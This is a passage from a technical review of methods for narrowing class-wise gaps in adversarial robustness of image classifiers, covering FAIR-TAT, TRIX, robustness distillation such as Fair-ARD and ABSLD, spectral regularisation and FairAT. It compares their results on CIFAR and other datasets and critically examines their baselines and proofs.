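| TRADES with CFA | 50.3 → 49.8 | 21.3 → 24.0 | 65.4 → 68.6 |

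Adding targeted attacks to CFA raised worst-class robust accuracy by 4.8 points with PGD training and 2.7 with TRADES, and lowered the average by about half a point in both cases. The improvement in clean accuracy is easier to understand, since targeted attacks are generally weaker and interfere less with learning the clean images. FAIR-TAT did not help every method. When Medi and colleagues added it to Friendly Adversarial Training with CFA, the average fell from 49.4% to 44.3% and worst-class accuracy from 22.6% to 22.1%. (Friendly Adversarial Training stops each attack soon after it succeeds, much like BAT.)

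On CIFAR-100, the paper reports the average accuracy of the weakest 10% of classes, a steadier measure than the accuracy of the single worst class. With TRADES, FAIR-TAT raised this average from 1.7% to 4.8% and overall robust accuracy from 25.9% to 26.7%. But the TRADES baselines on this dataset look unreliable, because adding ordinary weight averaging lowered overall robust accuracy to 14.9%.

Medi and colleagues also tested their networks on 18 common types of image corruption. FAIR-TAT had higher worst-class accuracy than PGD training on eight of them, including snow (63% versus 53%), and lower accuracy on three. For the other seven, the two networks' figures are the same to the nearest percentage point. Two separately trained networks are unlikely to match this often, and the cause may be a copying error, so these results deserve little weight.

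### TRIX and mixed attacks

If targeted attacks are weaker, training every class on them could leave the hard classes poorly protected. Medi, Jung and Keuper examined this in their next paper, *TRIX* (2025), by comparing ordinary TRADES with a version that used only targeted attacks, with the targets drawn uniformly. Under PGD at 4/255, the targeted version was less robust on the weak classes and slightly more robust on some strong ones.

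TRIX therefore uses both kinds of attack. It calculates class weights with DAFA's formula. Classes whose weights are above the batch average get untargeted attacks, and the others get targeted attacks towards a random wrong class. In the three-class example above, cat would get untargeted attacks, while dog and truck would get targeted ones. TRIX thus treats dog as a strong class, though only because cat is similar to it and harder.

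TRIX chooses the attack using the probabilities from clean images. After 70 epochs it recalculates the weights from attacked images and, like DAFA, uses them to scale the clean loss and the margins. Hard classes therefore tend to get larger margins, the opposite of FAIR-TAT's rule.

Medi and colleagues tested TRIX with Adaptive Auto Attack over five runs. The table lists robust accuracies for TRADES, DAFA and TRIX in that order.

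| Dataset | Network | Average, TRADES / DAFA / TRIX (%) | Worst class, TRADES / DAFA / TRIX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 49.7 / 49.5 / 49.1 | 23.1 / 30.2 / 32.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 49.9 / 49.5 / 49.2 | 23.4 / 30.3 / 31.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 50.1 / 51.9 / 52.1 | 24.1 / 33.2 / 34.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 25.6 / 25.1 / 25.4 | 1.5 / 2.4 / 2.9 |
| STL-10 | ResNet-18 | 29.9 / 29.9 / 29.9 | 7.6 / 10.6 / 11.0 |

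TRIX had the highest worst-class accuracy in every row, but its lead over DAFA was small. On CIFAR-10 the lead was 2.5 points with a ResNet-18 and 0.7 with the closely related PreAct-ResNet18, while each worst-class figure varied by about a point between runs and checkpoints. With the WRN-28-10, TRIX seems to improve the average by 2 points over TRADES, but that baseline was weak. Lee and colleagues' TRADES network of similar size averaged 54.0%, higher than any of the three here.

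An ablation under PGD on CIFAR-10 shows what the mixture of attacks adds.

| Weights and margins | Average robust accuracy, untargeted → mixed attacks (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy, untargeted → mixed attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54.5 → 53.9 | 26.8 → 28.2 |
| Margins only | 54.6 → 53.5 | 31.2 → 30.7 |
| Both | 54.2 → 53.2 | 36.5 → 38.9 |

DAFA's margins and weights raise worst-class accuracy from 26.8% to 36.5%. Mixing the attacks adds another 2.4 points but lowers average accuracy by about 1 point. When combined with the margins alone, mixing slightly lowered worst-class accuracy, so its benefit is uncertain.

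The FAIR-TAT results also differ between the two papers. For TRADES with FAIR-TAT on a PreAct-ResNet18, the first paper reports a worst-class accuracy of 20.8% and the second reports 27.7%, with almost the same average accuracy. The TRADES baseline rose too, from 18.7% to 23.4%. Different training and testing procedures can therefore change worst-class accuracy by more than TRIX's lead over DAFA.

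### Shared ideas and conflicting rules

All four methods assume that a class's robustness depends on the classes similar to it as well as on its own difficulty. This changes how they treat a class such as airplane, which is fairly robust but is often predicted for images of other classes. Sun and colleagues found images of birds against blue skies that a PGD-trained network misclassified as airplanes. FAIR-TAT would often use airplane as a target, so that the network learns to resist this mistake. DAFA would move weight from airplane to bird.

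The methods disagree about how to treat a hard class during training:

| Method | Weight on the clean loss | Margin | Direction of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAFA | Higher | Larger | Untargeted |
| BAT | Unchanged | Usually smaller, since the attack stops at the boundary | Untargeted, with a penalty for uneven predictions |
| FAIR-TAT | Unchanged | Smaller | Towards classes that attract many errors |
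| TRIX | Higher | Larger | Untargeted; random targets for strong classes only |

The conflict over margins is the same as that between FRL and CFA, and the type of training again partly explains it. DAFA and TRIX build on TRADES, while FAIR-TAT gained most with PGD training. But FAIR-TAT also improved the worst class under TRADES while using smaller margins for hard classes, so targeted attacks may matter more there than the margin rule.

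The rules for choosing targets are harder to reconcile. BAT aims to make an attacked cat look equally like a dog and a truck, even though cats resemble dogs more. TRIX lets attacks on cats move towards dog, on the grounds that weak classes need the strongest attacks. FAIR-TAT uses targeted attacks for every class, which made weak classes less robust in the TRIX paper's comparison. That comparison drew targets uniformly and used equal margins, so it does not directly contradict FAIR-TAT's results. It suggests, however, that targeted attacks alone are not enough to protect weak classes.

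Giving hard classes more weight on their clean images is the simplest change and the best supported. In DAFA, it helped with both TRADES and PGD training, and it contributed more than any change to the margins did.

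## Softer labels and distillation from a robust teacher

Most of the methods so far change a class's weight or the attacks on its images, but another group changes the labels. An ordinary training label is "one-hot", giving the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. A soft label moves some of that probability to the other classes. The simplest method, label smoothing, gives the true class 1 − γ and divides γ equally among the rest.

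Soft labels can also come from another network. In robustness distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger network that is already robust (the teacher). The aim is a robust network small enough for phones and similar devices.

### Temperature and the distillation loss

A classifier converts its output scores z into probabilities with

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

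where τ is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher gives a picture of a cat the scores 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck.

| Temperature | Cat (%) | Dog (%) | Truck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9 | 11.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 25.9 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 42.2 | 34.6 | 23.2 |

A higher temperature makes the label softer. Unlike label smoothing, temperature keeps the order of the wrong classes, so the label for a cat image still gives dog a higher probability than truck.

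A common distillation method, RSLAD (robust soft label adversarial distillation), minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'),\,T(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x),\,T(x)\big)$$

where S and T are the student's and teacher's probabilities, x is a clean image, x′ its attacked version, and α the weight of the attacked images. The teacher's answer on the clean image serves as the label for both. An older method, Adversarial Robustness Distillation (ARD), uses the true label for the clean image.

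### The student's class gap

In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation from the Perspective of Robust Fairness* (2023), Yue, Mou and colleagues examined whether students inherit their teacher's robustness gap between classes. Their teacher was a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10. The table gives AutoAttack results.

| Network | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) | Class gap (points) |
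|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6 | 23.3 | 29.3 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES without a teacher | 49.0 | 21.2 | 27.8 |
| ResNet-18, ARD | 49.1 | 16.9 | 32.2 |
| ResNet-18, RSLAD | 51.2 | 20.9 | 30.3 |

The gap in robust accuracy between classes was slightly wider in the students than in the teacher. RSLAD raised the average by 2.2 points over TRADES, but none of the four distillation methods tested improved on TRADES for the worst class. The students lost accuracy relative to the teacher mainly on hard classes. The ARD student kept 93% of the teacher's robust accuracy on automobiles but only 73% on cats, although it kept 95% on dogs, another hard class.

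Yue and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the student's smaller capacity and to losses that treat all classes alike. Larger students had less variation between classes relative to their average, which supports the first cause. But capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because when the teacher was also a ResNet-18, with 21.2% on its worst class, the ARD student still reached only 17.0%. More robust teachers did not solve the problem either. One with a worst-class accuracy of 29.2% produced an ARD student with 18.1%.

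### Fair-ARD's class weights

Yue and colleagues' remedy, Fair-ARD, multiplies each class's distillation loss by a weight. It counts how many PGD steps each training image withstands before the student misclassifies it, up to ten, and averages the counts for class i to get κ_i. The weight is

$$\omega_i = \frac{1}{\kappa_i^{\,\beta}}$$

rescaled so that the weights average 1. With β = 2, their usual setting, a class that withstands four steps on average gets four times the weight of one that withstands eight. The step count separates images that fail at once from images that nearly survive, which a class's error rate does not.

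They added the weights to four distillation methods, including IAD, which relies only partly on the teacher, and MTARD, which adds a second, non-robust teacher for clean images. These AutoAttack results are for ResNet-18 students.

| Distillation method | Average robust accuracy, without → with weights (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy, without → with weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 49.1 → 49.1 | 16.9 → 29.2 |
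| IAD | 49.0 → 49.3 | 18.6 → 25.6 |
| RSLAD | 51.2 → 51.2 | 20.9 → 25.1 |
| MTARD | 46.1 → 50.6 | 16.1 → 22.6 |

Worst-class accuracy rose in every row, and average accuracy never fell. The 12.3-point gain for ARD is the least typical, because Yue and colleagues chose β on that combination and ARD started well below TRADES. Compared with TRADES, the gain is 8.0 points. Some of that gain does not depend on a teacher, since applying the same weights to TRADES raised its worst-class accuracy from 21.2% to 25.9%.

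### How a label's sharpness affects a class

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, change the labels instead of the weights. They first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without a teacher, using PGD adversarial training, and compared a smoothing coefficient of 0.2 for every class with coefficients of 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones. With the separate coefficients, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1% on the two hardest classes, while the average hardly changed (52.1% to 52.4%).

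The gradient of the loss explains why this can work. For the true class's output score, the gradient is p − q, where p is the network's probability for that class and q is the label's. At p = 0.65, the gradient is zero for an easy class with a label of 0.65, but it has magnitude 0.30 for a hard class with a label of 0.95. Sharper labels therefore act somewhat like heavier weights, except that they also change the probability at which the gradient reaches zero.

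Zhao and colleagues also state a theorem that, with two classes, using a sharper label for the hard class and a softer one for the easy class reduces the difference in error between the classes. The proof in the conference version, *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2023), treats training as a single gradient step from a network that gives both classes a probability of 0.5. It then assumes that a smaller difference between the classes' gradients means a smaller difference in error, which may not hold over a full training run.

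Another problem is that the theorem measures error by cross-entropy, which depends on confidence as well as correctness. Even if a network classifies every image in a class correctly, its cross-entropy on that class is 0.43 when it exactly matches a label of 0.65, compared with 0.05 for a label of 0.95. Softening the easy class's labels can therefore narrow the measured gap without correcting any mistakes on the hard class. The accuracies in the smoothing experiment are much better evidence.

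### ABSLD's temperature rule

Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation (ABSLD) keeps RSLAD's loss but gives the teacher a separate temperature for each class. After every epoch it updates the temperature of class k:

$$\tau_k \leftarrow \tau_k - \eta\,\frac{R_k - \bar R}{\max_i |R_i - \bar R|}$$

R_k is the student's cross-entropy on class k, R̄ is the average over classes, and η is 0.1. All temperatures start at 1 and usually stay between 0.5 and 5. If cat, dog and truck have losses of 1.9, 1.4 and 0.6, the average is 1.3. Truck's loss is furthest from the average, so its temperature changes by the full 0.1, rising to 1.10. Cat's falls to 0.91 and dog's to 0.99. ABSLD keeps separate temperatures for clean and attacked images, because a class can be hard in only one of the two forms.

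Because the rule divides by the largest deviation, one class's temperature always changes by 0.1, however small the gap has become. But raising the temperature for an easy class softens its labels, which makes the student less confident on that class. This raises the class's cross-entropy and slows or reverses the next increase in temperature.

This feedback seems to matter. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the adaptive rule with fixed temperatures of 0.5 for hard classes and 5 for easy ones, worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 31.0% to 24.4%, and average accuracy fell by 4.9 points. But these values were extreme, since a temperature of 5 leaves little information in a label, and moderate fixed temperatures might have done better.

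If the teacher misclassifies a cat as a dog, lowering the temperature sharpens the label and makes the mistake more confident. The paper's second theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the teacher is right on average.

### ABSLD against Fair-ARD

These are Zhao and colleagues' AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Fair-RSLAD is RSLAD with Fair-ARD's weights.

| Training | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) |
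|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no teacher | 48.2 | 25.9 |
| RSLAD | 51.3 | 25.5 |
| Fair-ARD | 48.0 | 25.1 |
| Fair-RSLAD | 50.7 | 25.4 |
| ABSLD | 50.3 | 31.0 |

The closest comparison is with Fair-RSLAD, which has the same underlying loss. ABSLD was 5.6 points better on the worst class and 0.4 points worse on average. With MobileNet-v2, ABSLD reached 30.3% on the worst class and 48.7% on average, against 27.6% and 46.6% for Fair-ARD. On CIFAR-100, ABSLD averaged 5.6% on the weakest tenth of classes and 25.4% overall, against 3.9% and 26.2% for Fair-RSLAD.

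Fair-ARD does much worse here than in its own paper, where its worst-class accuracy was 29.2%, only 1.8 points below ABSLD's result here. Plain RSLAD, however, does better here, with 25.5% instead of 20.9%. One likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best mean of average and worst-class accuracy, which favours a high worst-class score for every method. With that choice, Fair-ARD's weights added nothing to RSLAD, so their earlier 4.2-point gain may have been no larger than what a better checkpoint provides. ABSLD still gained 5.5 points over RSLAD.

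### The rule and the teacher

Zhao and colleagues also used label smoothing to adjust the labels by class without a teacher. Together with the RSLAD result, this lets us roughly separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of adjusting labels by class.

| Source of the soft labels | Average robust accuracy, same rule for all → class-specific rule (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy, same rule for all → class-specific rule (%) |
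|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 47.2 → 46.1 | 18.0 → 25.7 |
| Teacher | 51.3 → 50.3 | 25.5 → 31.0 |

The class-specific rule raised worst-class accuracy by 7.7 points without a teacher and 5.5 with one, and lowered average accuracy by about 1 point in both cases. The teacher raised the average by about 4 points. It also seems to have added 5.3 to 7.5 points on the worst class, but this probably overstates its contribution, because RSLAD also has a separate term for clean images that the smoothing baseline lacks. TRADES has such a term too, and it reached 25.9% on the worst class without a teacher, while the smoothing baseline scored close to PGD adversarial training (46.4% on average and 16.8% on the worst class).

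Compared with TRADES, the teacher raised the average by 3.1 points but did not improve the worst class. ABSLD improves on TRADES in both the average and the worst class because the teacher raises the average by more than ABSLD's rule lowers it. Weight perturbation could similarly hide the drop caused by FAAL. Using a teacher also requires first training a much larger robust network.

The student can still have a smaller class gap than its teacher. ABSLD's gap was 19.3 points, while Yue and colleagues measured 29.3 for a teacher of the same type.

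Changing the labels also combines well with other remedies. Adding class weights to ABSLD raised worst-class accuracy to 31.8%. Adding both class weights and larger margins for hard classes raised it to 35.0%, while average accuracy fell to 49.2%. This fits the pattern that larger margins help hard classes when training includes clean images, as it does in ABSLD.

### FERD and distillation without the training data

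The owner of a teacher network may be unable to share its training images. Data-free distillation replaces them with synthetic images from a generator trained to produce images that the teacher recognises. *FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that students trained this way tend to be strong and weak on the same classes as the teacher, even when the generator produces the same number of images for each class.

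*FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025 preprint) first changes the class proportions of the synthetic images. It attacks the images and measures how far the teacher's highest score for a wrong class exceeds its score for the right class. The generator then makes more images of the classes with higher averages on this measure. The weakest class received 31.4% of the samples instead of 10%.

The other two changes concern which wrong answers an attack produces. FERD identifies the internal features that small disturbances affect most and penalises the generator if those features point towards particular classes. It then attacks the images with a modified PGD that changes the teacher's prediction while pushing it towards an even spread over all classes. BAT added a penalty to the training loss for a similar purpose.

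On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 student, FERD had an average robust accuracy of 40.1% and a worst-class accuracy of 20.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 36.4% and 18.5% for the best earlier data-free method. But the gap between average and worst-class accuracy grew from 17.9 to 19.3 points. The fairness measure that Li and colleagues emphasise, the standard deviation between classes divided by the average, fell from 0.351 to 0.325. Multiplying these ratios by the averages gives standard deviations of 12.8 and 13.0 points, so the ratio fell because the average rose.

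An ablation in the preprint suggests that the class proportions affect worst-class accuracy more than average accuracy. Removing them lowered worst-class accuracy under PGD from 38.6% to 34.6%, and the average by only 0.7 points. But the published version reports FERD's worst-class accuracy under PGD as 20.4%, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The AutoAttack results changed by little more than a point between versions.

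### Labels for the alteration itself

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, use no teacher and treat all classes alike. They extend the label with extra entries that record which alteration an image has undergone. If y is the one-hot class label and z the one-hot label for the alteration, the new label is

$$\tilde y = \big[(1-\delta)\,y,\ \delta z\big]$$

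With δ = 0.03, the label assigns 0.97 to the true class and 0.03 to the alteration. This is meant to teach the network to separate an image's content from changes made to it.

They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for ten epochs with PGD adversarial training and tested it with 40 steps of PGD at a margin of 0.03, close to 8/255. The new labels raised robust accuracy from 29.7% to 67.3% and clean accuracy from 67.8% to 73.3%. (The "53.50%" improvement in the abstract is the relative reduction in robust error.)

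The robust accuracy needs confirmation from a stronger attack such as AutoAttack, which Amerehi and Healy did not use. PGD lowered the accuracy of the ordinary adversarially trained network by 38 points but lowered the new network's by only 6, a surprisingly large difference for moving 3% of the label. The attack may have failed, possibly because it could change the extra outputs instead of the class.

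Even taken at face value, the results show little narrowing of the class gap. The standard deviation between classes fell from 15.8 to 15.3 points under attack and from 17.8 to 16.8 on clean images, still above the clean-image figure of 15.7 for the network before adversarial training. Amerehi and Healy don't report worst-class accuracy. Uniform smoothing, another label change that ignores class, also did little for the worst class in Zhao and colleagues' tests, with an accuracy of 18.0% compared with 16.8% for ordinary PGD training.

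## Worst-class robustness on unseen images: spectral regularisation and hard examples

CFA, DAFA and FAAL decide how to treat each class based on the network's performance on training images. But networks partly memorise those images, so a class can seem robust in training and still be weak on new images. In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, Jin and colleagues argue that this limits methods that reweight classes, and they instead penalise a property of the network's overall pattern of mistakes. In *Fairness is essential for robustness*, Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025) vary the individual images that are hardest for the network to classify.

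### Training accuracy as a guide to test accuracy

Jin and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the training and test images of CIFAR-10 and found that the weakest class in one set may not be the weakest in the other. They also compared how the classes ranked by robustness in the two sets. The rankings were less similar after fine-tuning with FRL or FAAL than after ordinary adversarial training, and more similar with their own method than with either. If the rankings differ, a reweighting method can put its extra weight on the wrong class. This risk is especially high for FAAL, because it can put more than half the weight in a batch on a single class.

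Agreement may be lower partly because reweighting brings the classes closer together. When two classes differ by only a point or two, chance can easily reverse their order. This is probably not the whole explanation, since Jin and colleagues' method also narrows the gap.

They write that FRL, WAT and FAAL all take their weights from training performance, but FRL and WAT take theirs from performance on held-out images. The objection therefore applies only to FAAL, and the low agreement after FRL must have another cause.

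### The confusion matrix and its spectral norm

The robust confusion matrix records which wrong answers the network gives under attack. Each column stands for a true class and each row for an answer, and the diagonal, where correct answers would go, is zero. Suppose that under attack a network classifies 50% of cats as dogs and 10% as trucks, 35% of dogs as cats and 5% as trucks, and 8% of trucks as cats and 7% as dogs. With the classes in the order cat, dog, truck, the matrix is

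$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.35 & 0.08\\ 0.50 & 0 & 0.07\\ 0.10 & 0.05 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns sum to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.15, the robust errors of their respective classes. The largest column sum, written ‖C‖₁, is the worst-class robust error.

The spectral norm, ‖C‖₂, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Here it is about 0.52, and the vector stretched most is (0.99, 0.06, 0.14), which points almost entirely towards cat. The norm is never lower than the average class error (0.38 here), so a low norm requires a low average error.

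However, the norm also depends on which wrong classes the network predicts. Suppose a network with ten classes makes mistakes only on cats, and gets 60% of them wrong. If it labels all of those cats as dogs, the norm is 0.60. If it spreads them evenly over the nine other classes, the norm is 0.20. A network could therefore reduce the norm by two-thirds without classifying any more cats correctly.

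### From training images to unseen images

Jin and colleagues connect the norm to the worst-class error on unseen images with the bound

$$\|C_{\text{unseen}}\|_1 \;\le\; \nu\,\|C_{\text{train},\gamma}\|_2 + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\nu^2 K}{(m-8K)\,\gamma^2}\Big[\Phi + \log\frac{nm}{\delta}\Big]}\right)$$

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. K is the number of classes, m the number of training images in the smallest class, and n the number of layers. Φ grows with the size of the network, its weights and its inputs. The training matrix also counts near misses, images that the network gets right by a score difference of less than γ.

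The derivation starts from a theorem by Morvant, Koço and Ralaivola (2012), which bounds the difference between the training and true confusion matrices for a network with random noise in its parameters. If the noise changes the scores by less than γ/4, the bound also holds for the network without noise, as long as narrowly correct predictions count as errors. Jin and colleagues extend this to attacked images with a result from *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) that bounds the effect of such noise under attack. The factor ν then converts the spectral norm into the largest column sum.

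In practice the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. Jin and colleagues run most of their experiments with γ = 0, which makes the second term infinite. Their other setting, γ = 0.1, is little better. For a ten-layer network with 512 units per layer and CIFAR-10 images, the second term is about 28,000, leaving out a constant factor, even under the very favourable assumption that no layer can stretch its input. An error rate cannot exceed 1. Xiao and colleagues calculated their own bound, which has nearly the same complexity term, for a VGG network (an older image classifier) on CIFAR-10. It was about 6 × 10¹⁰, while the actual gap between robust training and test accuracy was 51 percentage points.

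The first term may be loose as well. Jin and colleagues generated a million random matrices for ten classes and never needed a ν above 1.16. But random matrices tend to have similar errors in every column, unlike real networks. In the example with the evenly spread cat errors, ν has to be 3.

This bound gives little reason to choose the spectral norm as the quantity to reduce, although a loose bound can still identify one worth reducing. Only the second term accounts for the difference between training and unseen images, and it does not contain the confusion matrix. The proof also assumes, incorrectly, that noise in the parameters cannot lower any single entry of the matrix once near misses count as errors. If a network scores "dog" slightly above "deer" for a picture of a cat, a little noise can reverse that order and move the error to another row. This does not change the column sums, so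 using them throughout repairs the argument. The repaired bound contains the worst-class training error in place of the spectral norm.

### A regulariser that reweights mistakes

The entries of the confusion matrix count errors, so like accuracies they give no gradient. Jin and colleagues replace each count with a loss L_ij, which covers the attacked images of class j that the network classifies as i. (They print it as a KL divergence whose order would make it infinite for a one-hot label. The reverse order gives ordinary cross-entropy.) The gradient of the regulariser is then

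$$\nabla\Psi = \sum_{i\neq j} u_i\,v_j\,\nabla L_{ij}$$

where v is the unit vector that the matrix stretches most and u is the direction of the result. The product u_i v_j is the rate at which the norm grows with entry ij. Training minimises the usual adversarial loss plus αΨ, with α = 0.3. The method computes u and v once per epoch, from the attacked training images. For the three-class matrix, the products are:

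| True class | Network's answer | Share of the class (%) | Weight u_i v_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog | 50 | 0.97 |
| Cat | Truck | 10 | 0.20 |
| Dog | Cat | 35 | 0.004 |
| Dog | Truck | 5 | 0.01 |
| Truck | Cat | 8 | 0.01 |
| Truck | Dog | 7 | 0.14 |

The method reweights the training images by type of mistake instead of by class, although Jin and colleagues present it as an alternative to explicit reweighting. Nearly all the extra weight goes to images of cats mistaken for dogs. Images of dogs, the second-weakest class, get almost none, much as in FAAL.

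The weights also come from training images, so the objection to FAAL applies here. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the method primarily to close the gap between training and test performance. They found about as much robust overfitting with the regulariser as with TRADES. The average gap between robust training and test accuracy was 5.5 points with the regulariser and 6.1 with TRADES, but they do not report the gap for the worst class.

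### Results and average robustness

The table shows AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 with γ = 0. In the first four rows, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks for two epochs. In the last row, they trained a network from scratch and compared the result with TRADES. The networks in the third and fourth rows had also been trained on a million synthetic images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Average robust accuracy, before → after (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy, before → after (%) |
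|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 52.5 → 53.5 | 23.2 → 36.3 |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES with AWP | 56.2 → 54.7 | 25.8 → 37.0 |
| WRN-28-10, synthetic images | 61.0 → 61.1 | 33.8 → 36.3 |
| WRN-70-16, synthetic images | 63.3 → 63.0 | 35.1 → 38.6 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, from scratch | 49.1 → 49.9 | 20.7 → 33.8 |

The first row shows one of the best results of any method so far, with gains of 13.1 points on the worst class and 1.0 on average. The strongest class also improved, from 77.1% to 78.5%. But two more epochs of training can raise the average without any regulariser, as in Zhang and colleagues' short run with WAT. Jin and colleagues do not report a control with the extra training but no regulariser, so the regulariser itself may have barely changed the average. On the network trained with AWP, the average fell by 1.5 points.

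The regulariser's average was higher than that of FAAL fine-tuning with AWP, by 1.0 point on the TRADES network and 0.7 points on the AWP network. Its worst-class result was 0.9 points higher on the TRADES network, which is within the usual variation between checkpoints, and the same on the AWP network.

The gains were much smaller for the networks with synthetic data, at 2.5 and 3.5 points. Those networks started with higher worst-class accuracy, so they may have had less room to improve. On Tiny ImageNet, worst-class accuracy rose from 0% to 2%, a difference of one test image.

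The result for training from scratch is sensitive to α. Worst-class accuracy was 24.4% at α = 0.2, 33.8% at 0.3 and 30.1% at 0.4. The jump of more than 9 points between 0.2 and 0.3 suggests that some of the gain at 0.3 is due to chance. The baseline is also unclear, because Jin and colleagues write that the method builds on TRADES, but their figures for α = 0 are those of PGD training (47.4% average accuracy and 12.9% worst-class accuracy).

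Their implementation takes about 50% longer per epoch than TRADES. Reusing the previous epoch's attacked images to build the matrix reduces the extra time to 6%, with almost the same accuracy.

Two later papers apply the idea to other problems. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) penalises the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix to improve certified robustness. In *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) apply a spectral penalty to long-tailed data, without attacks. They report that the worst class's ratio of test to training accuracy rose. This is some evidence that the penalty can help a weak class generalise, though in their data a class is usually weak because it has few images.

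### FairAT and hard examples

Mou and colleagues call their method Fair Adversarial Training (FairAT), a name easily confused with Fairly Adversarial Training. Before each epoch, FairAT computes the current network's cross-entropy on every original training image and selects the images with the highest values as hard examples, regardless of class. It alters these with data augmentation, such as Cutout, which blanks out part of an image. It then trains with TRADES on the altered hard examples and the remaining unaltered images.

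AlphaGalileo's press release on the method, *Fair Adversarial Training by Identifying and Augmenting Hard Examples*, describes the selection as based on the network's uncertainty. Cross-entropy is not strictly a measure of uncertainty, because it is also high when the network is confident and wrong. The distinction matters little here, because when Mou and colleagues selected images by entropy, which does measure uncertainty and needs no label, worst-class accuracy under PGD was 33.9%, compared with 34.0% for cross-entropy.

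The paper's main claim is that, under AutoAttack, FairAT improves average robustness by 2.13 points and worst-class robustness by 4.50 points over Fairly Adversarial Training for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracies converted from the paper's errors.

| Training | Clean, average (%) | Robust, average (%) | Robust, worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.6 | 45.6 | 19.7 |
| TRADES (β = 6) | 86.2 | 50.8 | 25.2 |
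| FRL | 84.3 | 44.8 | 28.7 |
| Fairly Adversarial Training | 84.1 | 50.5 | 27.7 |
| FairAT | 84.7 | 52.6 | 32.2 |

TRADES is the more informative baseline, because FairAT without augmentation is TRADES. Compared with TRADES, FairAT raised average robust accuracy by 1.8 points and worst-class robust accuracy by 7.0, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.6. On a PreAct-ResNet18, the gains were 0.9 and 9.4 points, with no loss of clean accuracy. On SVHN, with the same small network, average robust accuracy rose from 48.1% to 53.1% and worst-class accuracy from 23.8% to 37.2%. Mou and colleagues did not compare FairAT with WAT, CFA or any later method.

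### Selection or added variety

Data augmentation makes the training set harder to memorise, so it could raise robust accuracy whichever images it alters. The obvious control is TRADES with the same augmentation on every image, but the paper's main comparisons do not include it. Mou and colleagues did vary the share of images they augmented from 5% to 100%, and at 100% no images are selected over others, but they tested these networks only with PGD. They chose to augment only some of the images, so augmenting all of them presumably did worse on that test.

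Results from networks trained with synthetic data suggest that variety alone does not narrow the class gap. The WRN-28-10 trained on a million extra images had much higher robust accuracy than Mou and colleagues' TRADES network, on average (61.0% against 50.8%) and on the worst class (33.8% against 25.2%). But its class gap was slightly wider, at 27.2 points against 25.6. FairAT reduced the gap to 20.4 points. This comparison is rough because the two groups trained their networks differently.

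Selection alone does not seem to be enough either. When Pethick and colleagues tested a method that trains more often on hard images without altering them, worst-class accuracy hardly changed. Repeating an image makes it easier to memorise, whereas augmentation gives the network a new version of it. FairAT's gain on the worst class therefore probably depends on both augmentation and selection. Augmentation adds variety, and selection applies more of it to the weak classes, because they supply a large share of the hard images.

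## The remedies compared: worst-class gains, average costs and measurement error

Most of these methods beat ordinary adversarial training in their own papers, but the papers use different networks, schedules and baselines. Zhang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They trained FAAL from scratch and compared it with TRADES, CFA and WAT, all using a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

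| Training | Clean, average (%) | Robust, average (%) | Robust, worst class (%) | Class gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.7 | 47.4 | 12.9 | 34.5 |
| CFA with PGD | 80.8 | 50.1 | 24.4 | 25.7 |
| FAAL with PGD | 82.2 | 49.1 | 33.7 | 15.4 |
| TRADES | 82.5 | 49.1 | 20.7 | 28.4 |
| CFA with TRADES | 80.4 | 50.1 | 26.5 | 23.6 |
| WAT | 80.4 | 46.2 | 30.7 | 15.5 |
| FAAL with TRADES | 81.6 | 48.5 | 33.6 | 14.9 |

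Of the three methods that build on TRADES, only CFA raised the average, but it left the widest gap between the average and the worst class. WAT and FAAL left almost the same gap, but about 20% of the reduction in WAT's gap came from a lower average, compared with about 4% for FAAL.

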